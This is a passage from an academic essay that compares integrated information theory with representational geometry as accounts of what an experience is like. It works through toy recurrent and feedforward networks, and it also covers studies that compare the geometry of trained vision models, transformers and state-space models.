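All three networks have this matrix at every step or layer. The patterns never change in the self-copiers or the feedforward copy, so the matrix doesn't either. The loop swaps the values of A and B at each step, which exchanges the patterns for 01 and 10 but doesn't change how many units differ between any two patterns.

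Recordings of the units show that the loop swaps 01 and 10 and the self-copiers do not. The difference disappears only when the experimenter reduces the recordings to distances.

IIT treats the three networks differently. In state 11, the loop is a complex with a system phi of 2 ibits. The two self-copiers don't influence each other, so separating them loses nothing and the pair has a system phi of zero. But each self-copier determines its own next state, so it is a complex on its own, with a system phi of 1 ibit. In the feedforward copy, no unit affects itself or anything that can affect it in return, so the network contains no complexes.

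The loop and the self-copiers have more similar cause-effect structures than these results suggest. The loop has two distinctions and two self-relations, giving it a structure Phi of 4 ibits. By the same formulas, each self-copier has one distinction and one self-relation, giving it a structure Phi of 2 ibits. Since the loop's two distinctions are not related to each other, its structure resembles those of two self-copiers side by side. According to IIT, the main difference is that the loop has one experience and the self-copiers have two.

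A small change to the loop produces a clearer difference in character. Suppose A takes the opposite of B's state, while B still takes A's. Starting from 11, this inverting loop goes through 01, 00 and 10 and then returns to 11. Inverting a unit in every pattern does not change the distances between them, so the matrix is again the same at every step. The pair is still a complex with a system phi of 2 ibits and two distinctions of 1 ibit each.

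But the inverting loop has no self-relations. If A is ON, its cause is that B was OFF and its effect is that B will be ON, and IIT counts an overlap only when the shared unit is in the same state. Structure Phi falls from 4 ibits to 2. The loop and the inverting loop are therefore both complexes with the same geometry but different cause-effect structures, so IIT conflicts here with the claim that geometry is sufficient to fix what an experience is like.

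### Rotating the patterns

Swapping or inverting units is a special case of a more general operation. If R is any rotation or reflection of activation space, and x and y are two patterns, then

|Rx − Ry|² = (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y) = |x − y|²

because RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves every pattern unchanged. Adding the same shift to all patterns does not affect the distances either. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe what this means for single neurons. A neuron's tuning curve shows how its firing depends on the stimulus. The tuning curves of a group of neurons determine its geometry, but the geometry does not determine the tuning curves, because a rotation replaces each curve with a mixture of the originals.

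A rotation can also change which units must influence which. In the earlier example, units A and B and units C and D had different responses to red, orange and blue lights but the same distances of 5, 12 and 13. Now suppose that, once the light goes off, A keeps its activation while B loses half of its activation at each step. Neither unit affects the other. For C and D to keep the same geometry as A and B by remaining a rotated and shifted version of them, they must follow these rules:

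- next C = 0.68 C + 0.24 D + 1.28
- next D = 0.24 C + 0.82 D − 0.96

After one step the activations are:

| Light | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Orange | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Blue | 14 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

In both networks, red and orange are now 2.5 apart, orange and blue 12, and red and blue about 12.26. The distances also match at every later step, although C and D influence each other and A and B do not. IIT's formulas are not well defined for activations that vary continuously, so we cannot compare values of system phi. But A and B do not form a whole under IIT, because cutting them apart removes no influence between them. Some rotations do not change the wiring. For example, if A and B both lost half their activation at each step, C and D would not need to influence each other either.

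Whether the rotation changes the organisation of the computation depends on what counts as a component. The mixture 0.6 C + 0.8 D behaves like A, apart from a constant, and −0.8 C + 0.6 D behaves like B. Kanai and Ma suggested that a system's own organisation may be clearest in weighted mixtures of its hardware elements. A functionalist who accepts such mixtures as components could conclude that C and D together have the same organisation as A and B.

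Kriegeskorte and Wei show that if noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus, the distances between activity patterns determine how well an ideal observer could tell the stimuli apart. They also determine what a linear readout, which adds up weighted activations, could extract. Other brain areas could therefore get the same information from a rotated code by adjusting their connections. So geometry is a good description of what a group of neurons makes available to the rest of the brain, but it doesn't show how the neurons in the group affect one another.

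A different similarity measure would help only in some cases. According to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), RSA and three other popular measures ignore rotations. Some alternatives detect rotations but still ignore how the neurons are numbered. Such a measure could distinguish A and B from C and D, but not the loop from the self-copiers, because at each step the two networks contain the same pair of tuning curves and the loop only swaps which unit has which.

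### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling preserves more than a rotation does, because it keeps the activation patterns themselves. A recurrent network applies one rule repeatedly:

state at step t + 1 = f(W × state at step t + input)

Here W contains the connection weights, and f is the rule that turns each unit's total input into its activation. The unrolled network uses the same W and f to get each layer from the one before, so if layer 1 matches step 1, layer 2 must match step 2, and so on. To unroll the two-unit loop, an engineer crosses the wires of the feedforward copy, so that A in each layer takes its state from B in the layer below, and B from A. For the input 10, successive layers are in states 10, 01 and 10, the same as the loop at successive steps.

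The two networks match on any measure that compares each layer of the unrolled network with the corresponding step of the loop, even one that tracks individual units. But according to IIT, the loop is a complex and the unrolled network contains none.

For the copying networks, comparing all the layers of the unrolled network instead of single layers makes little difference. If the input is brief and each layer returns to 00 afterwards, only one layer at a time carries the pattern, so the distances across all the units are the same as in that layer alone. If the input stays on and both layers of a two-layer copy hold a pattern, every distance doubles, but the correlation between the matrices is still 1. The choice of units would matter more in a network that transforms its input from step to step, because distances across all layers would mix several steps together.

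The exact match also assumes that units change in discrete steps and keep nothing from one step to the next. Biological neurons take time to respond, and Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that a simulation of them contains a loop from each neuron to itself, even in a feedforward network, because a neuron's next state depends on its present one. If IIT counts this loop as the neuron influencing itself, a feedforward chain of real neurons might contain many single-neuron complexes, though the chain as a whole would still have a system phi of zero.

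### The grid and the map

Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, built a pair of larger networks that each turn a simulated eye towards a bright dot. Seven receptors feed seven middle units, which drive four muscle units. Each middle unit connects to itself with a weight of 1 and receives input from its own receptor with a weight of 0.4. In the "grid", neighbouring middle units also excite each other with a weight of 0.075. The "map" has no lateral connections.

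A middle unit adds up the weights of its active inputs, *s*, and turns ON at the next step with probability

s⁵ ÷ (0.63⁵ + s⁵)

An OFF unit has about a 9 percent chance of turning ON when only its receptor is active. In the grid, the chance rises to about 20 percent if one neighbour is also active. An active neighbour alone has almost no effect, because a total input of 0.075 gives a chance of about 2 in 100,000.

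Both networks usually centred the dot within 50 steps, and over 2,000 simulations their median performance was indistinguishable. Grasso and colleagues also moved a dot slowly across the receptors, as in a brain-imaging experiment that maps the visual field. In both networks, when a receptor was active, its middle unit had about a 50 percent chance of being ON at the next step. There was about an 85 percent chance that an active middle unit's receptor had been ON. The networks' input-output functions, which give the probability of each muscle state for each active receptor, correlated at 0.9715.

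Their cause-effect structures differed far more. According to Grasso and colleagues, the grid is a single whole with 79 distinctions and many relations. Seven of the distinctions are for single units and 11 are for pairs that share a neighbour, such as A and B, or A and C. A and D share no inputs or outputs, so that pair adds no distinction. The map breaks into seven separate units with one distinction each. On this analysis, only the grid has the overlapping structure that IIT associates with experienced space.

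Grasso and colleagues compared encoding, decoding and behaviour, but did not calculate dissimilarity matrices. Judging from the weights, the matrices for single stationary dots would probably be nearly identical, since a dot affects one middle unit strongly and its neighbours hardly at all. Two adjacent dots would probably produce a difference, because each active unit in the grid would make the other more likely to turn ON. The grid and the map therefore nearly match in geometry, but only for a limited set of stimuli. The map's units also have loops to themselves, so it is not strictly feedforward. It is a noisy, seven-unit version of the two self-copiers with added inputs and outputs.

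The contrast may also depend on the version of IIT, because the paper predates IIT 4.0. When every unit is OFF, blocking the weak influence of one group of neighbours on the next hardly changes what happens next, so under IIT 4.0's formula the whole grid's system phi would be less than 0.0001 ibits. A single unit would have about 0.8 ibits because of its strong connection to itself. Under the exclusion postulate, the single units would be the complexes, and the grid would break up as the map does. Stronger lateral connections and weaker self-connections could make the grid a complex again, but they would also make its responses less like the map's.

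Grasso and colleagues draw a prediction from the dissociation. Suppose someone scrambles the connections from the receptors to the middle units, and scrambles the connections to the muscles to compensate. Both networks should still follow dots almost as well as before. In the grid, however, a dot moving smoothly across the receptors would activate units scattered across the lateral connections. IIT implies that if the grid had experiences, the dot would seem to jump between random locations.

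Geometry gives no reason to expect this change. Scrambling changes which unit responds to each position, but the distances between activity patterns do not depend on that. In these networks, the geometry barely represents spatial order even before the scrambling. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that when each neuron responds to just one stimulus, the patterns for nearby stimuli are as far apart as those for distant ones. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to overlapping regions, so their patterns can be closer for nearby positions. If scrambling merely reassigned those responses to different neurons, the distances would stay the same, and someone who thinks geometry is sufficient would expect space to look the same.

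### Counters with the same dynamics

Two networks can also match in how they pass from one overall state to the next. The two counting systems mentioned earlier belong to a set of three that Albantakis and colleagues describe, each with three on/off units. They work like an electronic tollbooth that opens the gate after eight valid coins. They all have eight internal states, move to the next state when a coin arrives and stay put otherwise. The networks differ in how their units are connected, and so in which combination of ON and OFF units stands for each count. IIT's results for state 100 are:

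| Network | System phi | Cause-effect structure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | Six distinctions, structure Phi of 21.01 ibits |
| Second | 2 ibits | Fewer distinctions and relations, structure Phi of 3.64 ibits |
| Third | 0 | Three separate complexes with small structures |

In the third network, unit A influences B and C but receives nothing back, which is why the three do not form a whole.

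*Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) had examined this kind of variation more systematically. It analysed all 40,320 deterministic networks of three on/off units in which every state has exactly one predecessor. Of these, 5,040 cycle through all eight states, so their cycles look the same if we ignore which units are on in each state. Four examples had integration values of 0, 0.84, 0 and 1.50 bits, though these values come from a simplified measure and are not comparable with the tollbooth results. In the most integrated example, each pair of units determines the next state of a different unit, while in one of the unintegrated examples no pair has an irreducible effect of its own.

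Networks with the same dynamics need not have the same geometry. An ordinary binary counter, written with the lowest digit first, changes all three units when it goes from three (110) to four (001). A counter that uses a Gray code changes only one unit at every step. Both counters cycle through the same eight states, but the distances between counts differ. Of the 40,320 networks, only 48 keep the Hamming distance between every pair of states unchanged after each step. In those 48, each unit copies or inverts one unit, and no two copy or invert the same one. The tollbooth networks are therefore evidence that networks with the same function and dynamics can have different cause-effect structures, but not that networks with the same geometry can.

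An older example comes closer to a match in both. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* describes four units that count in binary from 0 to 15 and start again. In one version the units influence one another. In the other, each unit independently repeats its own sequence from memory, with the fourth staying silent for eight steps and then firing for eight. Both versions produce the same firing pattern at every step, so the distances between patterns are also the same. An early version of phi is 0.19 or 4 bits for the interacting units, depending on the state, and always zero for the independent ones. However, the match covers only firing. The independent fourth unit needs internal state to keep track of eight steps, and the two versions would no longer match if the recordings included that state.

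Critics can use examples like these against IIT. Hanson and Walker's (2019) *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* considers a network with feedback and a feedforward version with the same number of states. Unlike an unrolled network, the feedforward version needs no extra units. The conversion works when the states fall into groups that move together, and those groups divide into smaller groups that also move together.

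For example, a counter with eight states can be built from three units whose connections run one way, apart from each unit's influence on itself. The count alternates between even and odd, so the first unit can track whether it is odd using only its own state. The counts 0 and 4 each lead to 1 or 5, and the other counts pair up similarly, so the second unit can distinguish these pairs using only its own state and the first unit's. The third unit distinguishes the counts within each pair and needs input from both of the others.

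Hanson and Walker argue that the two networks perform the same computation and differ only in which string of ones and zeros stands for each state. They conclude that a measure of consciousness should not depend on this labelling, but that IIT's Phi does.

The labels are less arbitrary once other parts of a system respond to individual units. Albantakis and Tononi describe three units interacting with an environment that changes state whenever all three are ON (111). A replacement network with the same transitions but different labels will generally reach 111 at a different point in the sequence, which changes the behaviour of the whole system. Restoring the original behaviour requires changing the environment as well. Relabelling the states is therefore a physical change with consequences outside the network, though this doesn't show that the wiring matters for experience.

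### How each view judges the two-unit networks

According to IIT, the loop has one minimal experience, the self-copiers have two, and the feedforward copy has none. The inverting loop also has one, but its character differs from that of the loop's experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* says that an experience is what it is "in an *absolute* sense, not relative to something else". IIT uses the other possible states to work out what the units' current states cause, but the current pattern's distance from the other three does not help determine the experience's character.

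If matching geometry is sufficient for experiences to have the same character, then all of these networks that have experiences have ones of the same character. This view can still deny, on other grounds, that some of the networks have experiences. Malach's account requires neurons to excite one another through recurrent loops, which seems to rule out the feedforward copy and the separate self-copiers. It gives no obvious reason to treat the loop and the inverting loop differently, unless very small networks are too simple for the theory. If matching geometry is only necessary, all the networks meet the condition, but their experiences might still differ. Fleming and Shea's (2024) version of the quality space hypothesis also allows for a difference, since it holds that relations are only part of an experience's character.

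A defender of geometry could reply that the matrix is too symmetrical to be a fair test. Every row contains the distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the distances can't determine which pattern is which, and Lyre's claim that an experience is individuated by its place in the structure would fail here anyway. The defender could also include the distances between patterns at different moments. After the input 11, the loop's state does not change, while the inverting loop's state moves a distance of 1. After 01, the loop's state moves a distance of 2, while the self-copiers' states do not change. Including these distances distinguishes all the recurrent networks in the example from one another. It still doesn't distinguish a loop from its unrolled version if we match the units layer by layer, because all the patterns are the same.

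Functionalists who think only inputs and outputs matter can count all three original networks as equivalent, because crossing the loop's output wires undoes any swap. For functionalists who think the organisation of the parts matters, the networks differ and need not share an experience. Left alone, the loop stays in two of its four states, the self-copiers stay in all four, and the inverting loop stays in none, so no one-to-one translation between their states could preserve the rules for how each state leads to the next. The feedforward copy also differs, because its second layer depends on a separate set of units.

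This verdict also depends on how often the networks are observed. Over two steps, the loop swaps its units' states and swaps them back, so it follows the same rule as the self-copiers. An experimenter who intervened freely but checked the result only every second step could not tell them apart. IIT selects the one-step description, under which the pair has a system phi of 2 ibits. Under the two-step description, each unit has 1 ibit and the pair has none. On Kanai and Ma's criterion, the loop and the self-copiers have different organisations over one step but the same organisation over two.

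## Whether similarity measures detect architecture in trained networks

The two-unit networks have the same geometry because their wiring was chosen to produce it. When networks learn a task, training sets their connection weights, and a feedforward network and a recurrent one might end up with quite different geometries. If they usually did, a researcher could infer a network's wiring from its dissimilarity matrix, and matched pairs like the loop and the self-copiers would hardly matter in practice.

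### Scoring candidates against a known network

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they reproduce brain recordings, and some have treated the ranking as evidence about the brain's wiring. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this inference by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They compared this target with six image-recognition networks, one of which shared its architecture. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The others were a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a transformer and a "mixer", which combines information across patches of the image. If a similarity score tracks architecture, the network that shares the target's architecture should score highest.

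One score came from linear regression, which predicts each unit of the target from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. For several layers of three of the targets, the candidate with the highest score had the wrong architecture. The recurrent CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network, so a neuroscientist who relied on the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had loops.

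Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA, did better. The right architecture scored highest for every target Han and colleagues tested, though some wrong architectures came close. The margin grew when they used all the target's units instead of a sample of 3,000 per layer. Both scores also worked better with realistic images than with textures and noise.

These conditions were easy because the target had no noise and one candidate had exactly the target's design. No candidate has exactly the brain's design, so a more realistic question is whether a score can identify the general type of network. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with new targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two types in 7 of the 18 layers of a convolutional target and 7 of the 24 layers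 of a transformer target.

### Comparisons with the brain

Similarity scores between networks and real brains vary even less with architecture. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision models with human brain responses, using both regression and RSA. Convolutional networks and transformers did almost equally well when other factors were the same. A model's training images made the largest and most consistent difference. Many models with clearly different internal representations had similarly high scores, which suggests that the standard methods may be too flexible. An earlier RSA study, *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021), compared 14 convolutional networks with brain-imaging data and found similar results with and without recurrent processing.

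One reason may be that these scores mostly reflect what all the networks have in common, rather than the features that distinguish their architectures. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke the representations of many networks into separate dimensions and looked for the ones that recurred across networks. These shared dimensions also best matched the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

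Behaviour doesn't reveal the architecture either. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, gave people and 15 networks the same task of sorting objects into eight categories. They made the images harder in ways that researchers associate with recurrent processing, for example by hiding 80 percent of the object. Accuracy rose with network size, and recurrence helped no more than additional feedforward layers. That makes sense if the extra layers perform similar computations to extra time steps, as they do exactly in an unrolled network.

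### The same function with a different geometry

So far the worry has been that different architectures can produce similar scores. The reverse also happens. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the simplest network with a hidden layer, in which

output = W₂ × W₁ × input

Here W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer, W₂ contains the weights out of it, and the hidden activation pattern is W₁ × input. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. The distances between hidden patterns stay the same if Q is a rotation, but change if Q stretches some directions more than others. The next layer then undoes the stretching.

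Braun and colleagues found weights that solved their task perfectly while the hidden patterns, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. They did something similar with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, and it still gave each training image the same label as before. The architecture did not change in either case. When they let the weights of two networks drift, constrained only to keep solving the task perfectly, the RSA correlation between the networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. A low RSA correlation therefore does not prove that two networks differ in architecture, or even in function.

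One way they change the geometry is to add a hidden unit that receives input but has no outgoing connections. The unit changes the distances but affects nothing else in the network. Like the third unit added to the two-unit network earlier, it shows that the geometry depends on which units a researcher counts.

Why, then, do trained networks so often resemble one another? Braun and colleagues considered several pressures that might force a network to adopt a geometry suited to its task. Neither good performance on new examples nor resistance to noisy inputs was enough. Resistance to noise in the weights was. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

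(sum of squared hidden activations) + (sum of squared outgoing weights) + a constant

because noise in the outgoing weights does more damage when the hidden units are very active, and noise in the incoming weights does more when the outgoing weights are large. Take a single hidden unit that has to produce an output of 4. An activation of 8 with an outgoing weight of 0.5 gives a sum of 64.25, while an activation of 2 with a weight of 2 gives 8, the lowest possible. In a whole network, minimising this sum determines the similarities among the hidden patterns completely, though it still allows rotations.

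Synapses are noisy, and common training methods favour small weights, so brains and artificial networks may well be under this pressure. That would explain why networks with different wiring can have matching geometries. The match would then reflect the task and the need for robustness, which feedforward and recurrent networks can share.

### Transformers and state-space models

A more current comparison is between two kinds of large language model, transformers and state-space models. A transformer processes each token (a word or word fragment) through a fixed stack of layers and can access its representations of earlier tokens. A state-space model such as Mamba instead compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state that it updates at every token, which makes it recurrent along the text.

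Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers and state-space models at several scales. Across about 500,000 token representations from general text, the transformers' activations varied mostly along a single direction, while the state-space models' activations varied much more evenly across directions. In Jamba2, which combines both kinds of layer, the attention (transformer) layers concentrated the variation, and the Mamba (state-space) layers after them spread it out again.

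The models looked alike in their local structure. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten tokens with the most similar representations in each model, and the two lists overlapped heavily at corresponding depths. The representations of particular kinds of fact, such as people's occupations, also matched well after the researchers evened out the overall spread of each model's patterns. A transformer reached this local agreement with Mamba after about 4 percent of its training.

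Whether the geometries match therefore depends on which distances are compared. Comparing raw distances would give most weight to the transformers' dominant direction and make the models look different, while comparing nearest neighbours would make them look similar. A theory that derives experience from geometry would need an independent reason to choose between these measures. The difference that does appear may also come from the transformers' attention rather than their lack of a recurrent state. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured only the representations that pass from layer to layer, not the recurrent state that Mamba carries from token to token. Under IIT, neither model's diagram would count as the causal structure of the chip that runs it.

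Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim of agreement, on weaker evidence, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activation patterns into features that are each active on relatively few tokens. They report that 99.98 percent of the features in a small Mamba model "align" with a feature in a small transformer. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they searched 32,768 transformer features for the one most often active on the same tokens. They counted an overlap above 0.35 as alignment, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the highest overlap they found was only 0.41. They set the threshold after seeing the scores and did not measure how much overlap random features would have.

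These comparisons suggest that two systems with a high similarity score probably distinguish the tested stimuli in similar ways, at the scale the measure emphasises. If the candidate architectures include the right one and the recordings are nearly complete, the highest score is also some evidence of which candidate is right. Otherwise, a high score gives little reason to think that two systems share their wiring.

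### Adding the time course

A single dissimilarity matrix doesn't show how the geometry changes while a system processes a stimulus. In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 15 people as they looked at 92 images, and calculated a matrix for each of three visual regions at each moment. The distinction between animate and inanimate things peaked in the highest region about 160 milliseconds after the image appeared, and in the middle region at about 260 milliseconds. If processing were a single forward sweep, the peak would have come first in the middle region.

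Kietzmann and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce these sequences of matrices, using 141,000 other images. The recurrent networks had connections within and between layers in both directions. The feedforward networks had about as many parameters, and each unit also had a connection to itself, so that its activity could build up over time. The researchers tested both kinds on the original 92 images and correlated the rise and fall of the average distance between patterns with brain data they had held back:

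| Visual region | Recurrent networks | Feedforward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Middle | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| High | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The average distance ignores which images are close together, but the recurrent networks also fit better when the researchers compared the full matrices moment by moment. The time course therefore separated two architectures that static scores often fail to separate, though the networks compared were similar in size. A feedforward network with enough extra layers within each region could in principle go through the same sequence of matrices, so inferring loops from the time course also depends on a limit to how many layers a brain region could contain.

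Researchers can also compare the rules by which activity changes, but this is not reliable by itself. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) reports that, on a measure of dynamics alone, untrained recurrent networks were the most similar to trained state-space models. A measure that combined geometry with dynamics grouped networks by architecture and distinguished trained from untrained ones.

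The most direct test of feedforward against recurrent dynamics comes from a preprint first posted in August 2026, *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026). It models a population's activity as

next state = A × current state + B × input + noise

so that A describes how the population would evolve without input. The size of A's largest eigenvalue measures how long a disturbance lasts. If it is 0.90, about 35 percent of the disturbance remains after ten steps, and if it is 0.93, about 48 percent remains. In recordings from 12 rats that were judging streams of clicks, the value rose from about 0.90 to 0.93 after the moment when the rat seemed to have settled on a choice.

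The rat data can't show whether loops cause the rise, so the study trained three recurrent and three feedforward architectures on a similar click task, to nearly equal accuracy. When a silent delay separated the clicks from the response, the change in the eigenvalue as a network settled on its choice was more positive in all three recurrent architectures (medians from +0.008 to +0.116) than in any of the feedforward ones (from −0.017 to +0.003). A recurrent network has to hold its choice in its own state during the delay, while the feedforward networks still had the clicks in their input window. When the clicks continued until the end of the trial, only one recurrent architecture scored above every feedforward one.

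This is evidence that dynamics can reveal architecture when a task requires memory, though the comparison included only three architectures on each side. The networks had equal accuracy, but their geometry was not matched, so the result does not show that the measure would separate two networks that RSA treats as identical. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* also reports that the estimate can be wrong for a feedforward chain that passes a signal from stage to stage. The true eigenvalue of such a chain is zero, but the method returned about 0.5. No measure of this kind could distinguish an unrolled network from its recurrent original if the researcher treated the unrolled network's successive layers as successive moments, because the two sets of states would be identical. Time courses can help distinguish them only if they follow the same physical units over time.

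### Disturbing the system

Intervening on connections reveals more about causal structure than any recording does. Kietzmann and colleagues used "virtual cooling" on their recurrent networks, gradually weakening chosen connections and measuring what changed. Recognition suffered most when they weakened the feedback connections into the layer modelling the early visual regions. The match with the highest region depended less on such feedback. Two networks that gave the same matrices when intact could respond differently to such weakening. For instance, weakening one copy of a connection in an unrolled network affects one time step, while weakening the original connection in the recurrent network affects them all.

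Researchers can't weaken selected connections so precisely in a healthy person, but they can disrupt recurrent processing by showing a second pattern just after an image, a technique called backward masking. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) describes an experiment that combined masking with electrical recordings and brain imaging. Recurrent processing altered the geometry from about 100 milliseconds in early visual cortex, and at about 175 and 300 milliseconds in a later area that responds to objects. So recurrent processing helps produce the geometry in a living brain, and an experimenter who disrupts it will usually change the geometry too.

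Even a successful test for loops could not distinguish all the networks that IIT treats as different. The grid and the map that follow a dot both contain loops, and so do the loop and the inverting loop, but IIT derives different cause-effect structures for the two members of each pair. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to measure how particular units respond when other units change. A similarity score or an eigenvalue for the whole population cannot reveal this.

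## Whether the structure lies within one experience or between experiences

A dissimilarity matrix describes the response to red only by comparing it with responses to other stimuli, so a matrix for red alone would contain a single zero. IIT instead derives a structure from a network in one state, and its proponents identify that structure with one experience. Someone who agrees that the character of an experience is a structure therefore still has to decide whether that structure consists of relations among the parts of one experience or among many possible experiences.

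Hendren and colleagues call IIT's method intrinsic because it describes a single experience "absolutely", without comparing it with any other. They contrast this method with the Qualia Structure paradigm, associated with the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, in which people judge how similar their experiences are. In 2025, for example, Kawakita and colleagues published a study of similarity judgments for 93 colours, which form 4,278 pairs. Hendren and colleagues concede that comparing two experiences is much easier than describing one.

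The labels exaggerate the contrast a little. Researchers calculate a cause-effect structure from outside the system, as Hendren and colleagues acknowledge, and the structure consists largely of relations. Tsuchiya's programme also allows for relations within an experience, such as the contrast between a red patch and the ticking of a clock heard at the same moment. The two sides disagree about whether comparisons with experiences a person is not having contribute to the one they are having.

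### Dependence on what is not happening

In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) imagine Alice, who sees her house on fire and worries about her cat. They argue that the meaning of her experience is present for her "here and now", regardless of what her brain might do next or how similar the experience is to other experiences. If geometry determined what her experience is like, the look of the orange flames would depend partly on how her brain would respond to blue.

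Suppose an engineer rewires the light sensor of the two-unit network with distances of 5, 12 and 13, so that blue light produces counts of 2 and 7 instead of 14 and 6. Blue is now 6 from red and 1 from orange. Under red light, the network is in the same state as before and its units affect one another in the same way, but red's position relative to the other responses has changed. If that position determines how red looks, then changing a pathway that is unused under red light has changed the experience of red.

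A defender of geometry can avoid this result by counting all the patterns the network could produce, as Malach does, and not just those the sensor delivers. The range of possible patterns is a property of the network itself. But the matrix from any experiment is then only a sample of the relevant geometry, and the sample depends on which stimuli the experimenter chose.

IIT's proponents can't object to appeals to possible states as such, because their own calculation depends on possible states. When both units of the copying loop are ON, its intrinsic effect information is 2 ibits, because only one of the four starting states leads to "both ON". Suppose an engineer changes the loop so that "both OFF" also leads to "both ON". A loop with both units ON still stays that way. But two of the four starting states now lead to "both ON", so intrinsic effect information falls to 1 ibit, and intrinsic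 cause information falls from 2 ibits to 0.5.

Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) give a larger example in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*. They simulated two networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 units. Eight units receive the stimulus, four detectors each monitor five of those eight, and a top unit responds when any detector is on. The detectors in B1 respond to short segments (01110, 01100 and 00110), while those in B2 respond to an odd number of active units in the centre (01110 and 00100). A stimulus containing 01110 produced identical activity in both networks, but their cause-effect structures differed solely because the detectors would have responded differently to other inputs. Mayner and colleagues calculated a representative part of each structure and assumed that each network was a complex.

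This example counts against inferring an experience from momentary activity alone, but not against geometry, because the two networks' geometries also differ. A detector in B1 responds the same way to 01110 and 01100 but not to 00100, while one in B2 responds the same way to 01110 and 00100 but not to 01100. Comparing responses across stimuli would therefore also distinguish the networks.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* discusses the objection that a computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. The objection targets computational theories, but it would also trouble IIT and the whole-space version of geometry, since both depend on what could have happened. It is less persuasive given that many ordinary properties involve possibilities. For example, a glass on a shelf is fragile now because it would break if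 it fell.

IIT's proponents can compare causal powers to a glass's fragility, and a place in a quality space to being the most fragile glass on the shelf, which can change when someone replaces a different glass. Hendren and colleagues still give alternatives some role, since they hold that a cause-effect structure can exist in an absolute sense only if the system could specify other structures, whether or not it ever does. But they deny that the distance to those alternatives is part of what the experience is like.

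### Intrinsic meaning and representation

The word "representational" in representational geometry suggests that activation patterns stand for stimuli. Mayner and colleagues start from the opposite end. For them, what an experience means to its subject is the same as how it feels, so the cause-effect structure supplies the meaning and a stimulus merely triggers it. They measure how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of some units with a triggering coefficient:

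triggering coefficient = log₂(p ÷ q) ÷ log₂(1 ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of the units' state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state and 0 if it makes no difference. One stimulus raised the probability that B1's top unit would be ON from about 0.44 to 0.87, which gives a coefficient of 0.83. Weighting every distinction and relation by its coefficient gives the part of the experience that counts as perception. In a dream the coefficients are close to zero, but the experience has the same kind of meaning.

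Mayner and colleagues then put B1 in three simulated environments. In the first, a process regularly produced segments of three active units. In the second, such segments appeared only when two shorter ones happened to overlap, and the third contained only noise. When the same segment arrived and the network settled into the same state, it had the same cause-effect structure, whichever environment it was in. But the state had something to represent only in the first environment. So according to IIT, representation is a relation between a system and its environment, and it does not determine what the experience is like.

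Mayner and colleagues still expect evolved brains to represent much, because evolution, development and learning shape their connections to suit their environments. A defender of geometry can also agree about dreams, since the distances between patterns don't depend on what produced them. The views differ over B1's response to a single segment. According to IIT, that response is meaningful because of what B1's units can cause, regardless of how far it lies from B1's other responses.

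### The choice of a distance

Geometry also depends on a measure that somebody has to choose. Instead of the straight-line distance, an experimenter could use the angle between two patterns as seen from the point of zero activity. This ignores overall activity, as Malach's finding about fading responses seems to require. But in the original two-unit network, it reverses the verdict on red:

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Angle |
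|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 5 | 45° |
| Orange and blue | 12 | about 48° |
| Red and blue | 13 | about 3° |

The same activations place red closest to orange on one measure and closest to blue on the other. If geometry fixes what an experience is like, something other than an experimenter's preference has to determine which measure applies.

The same question arises about people's judgments. Kleiner examines how Clark built a quality space from participants' judgments of whether one colour was more like a reference colour than another was. These judgments yield an ordering of similarities. Clark then used multidimensional scaling to place the colours in a space with numerical distances, which also adds infinitely many points that nobody has judged. Kleiner sees no reason for this step apart from mathematical convenience. Rosenthal instead counts just noticeable differences between colours,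 but the count depends on which physical changes the experimenter treats as continuous. Also, although people experience red as closer to orange than to blue, they don't experience it as a certain number of steps away.

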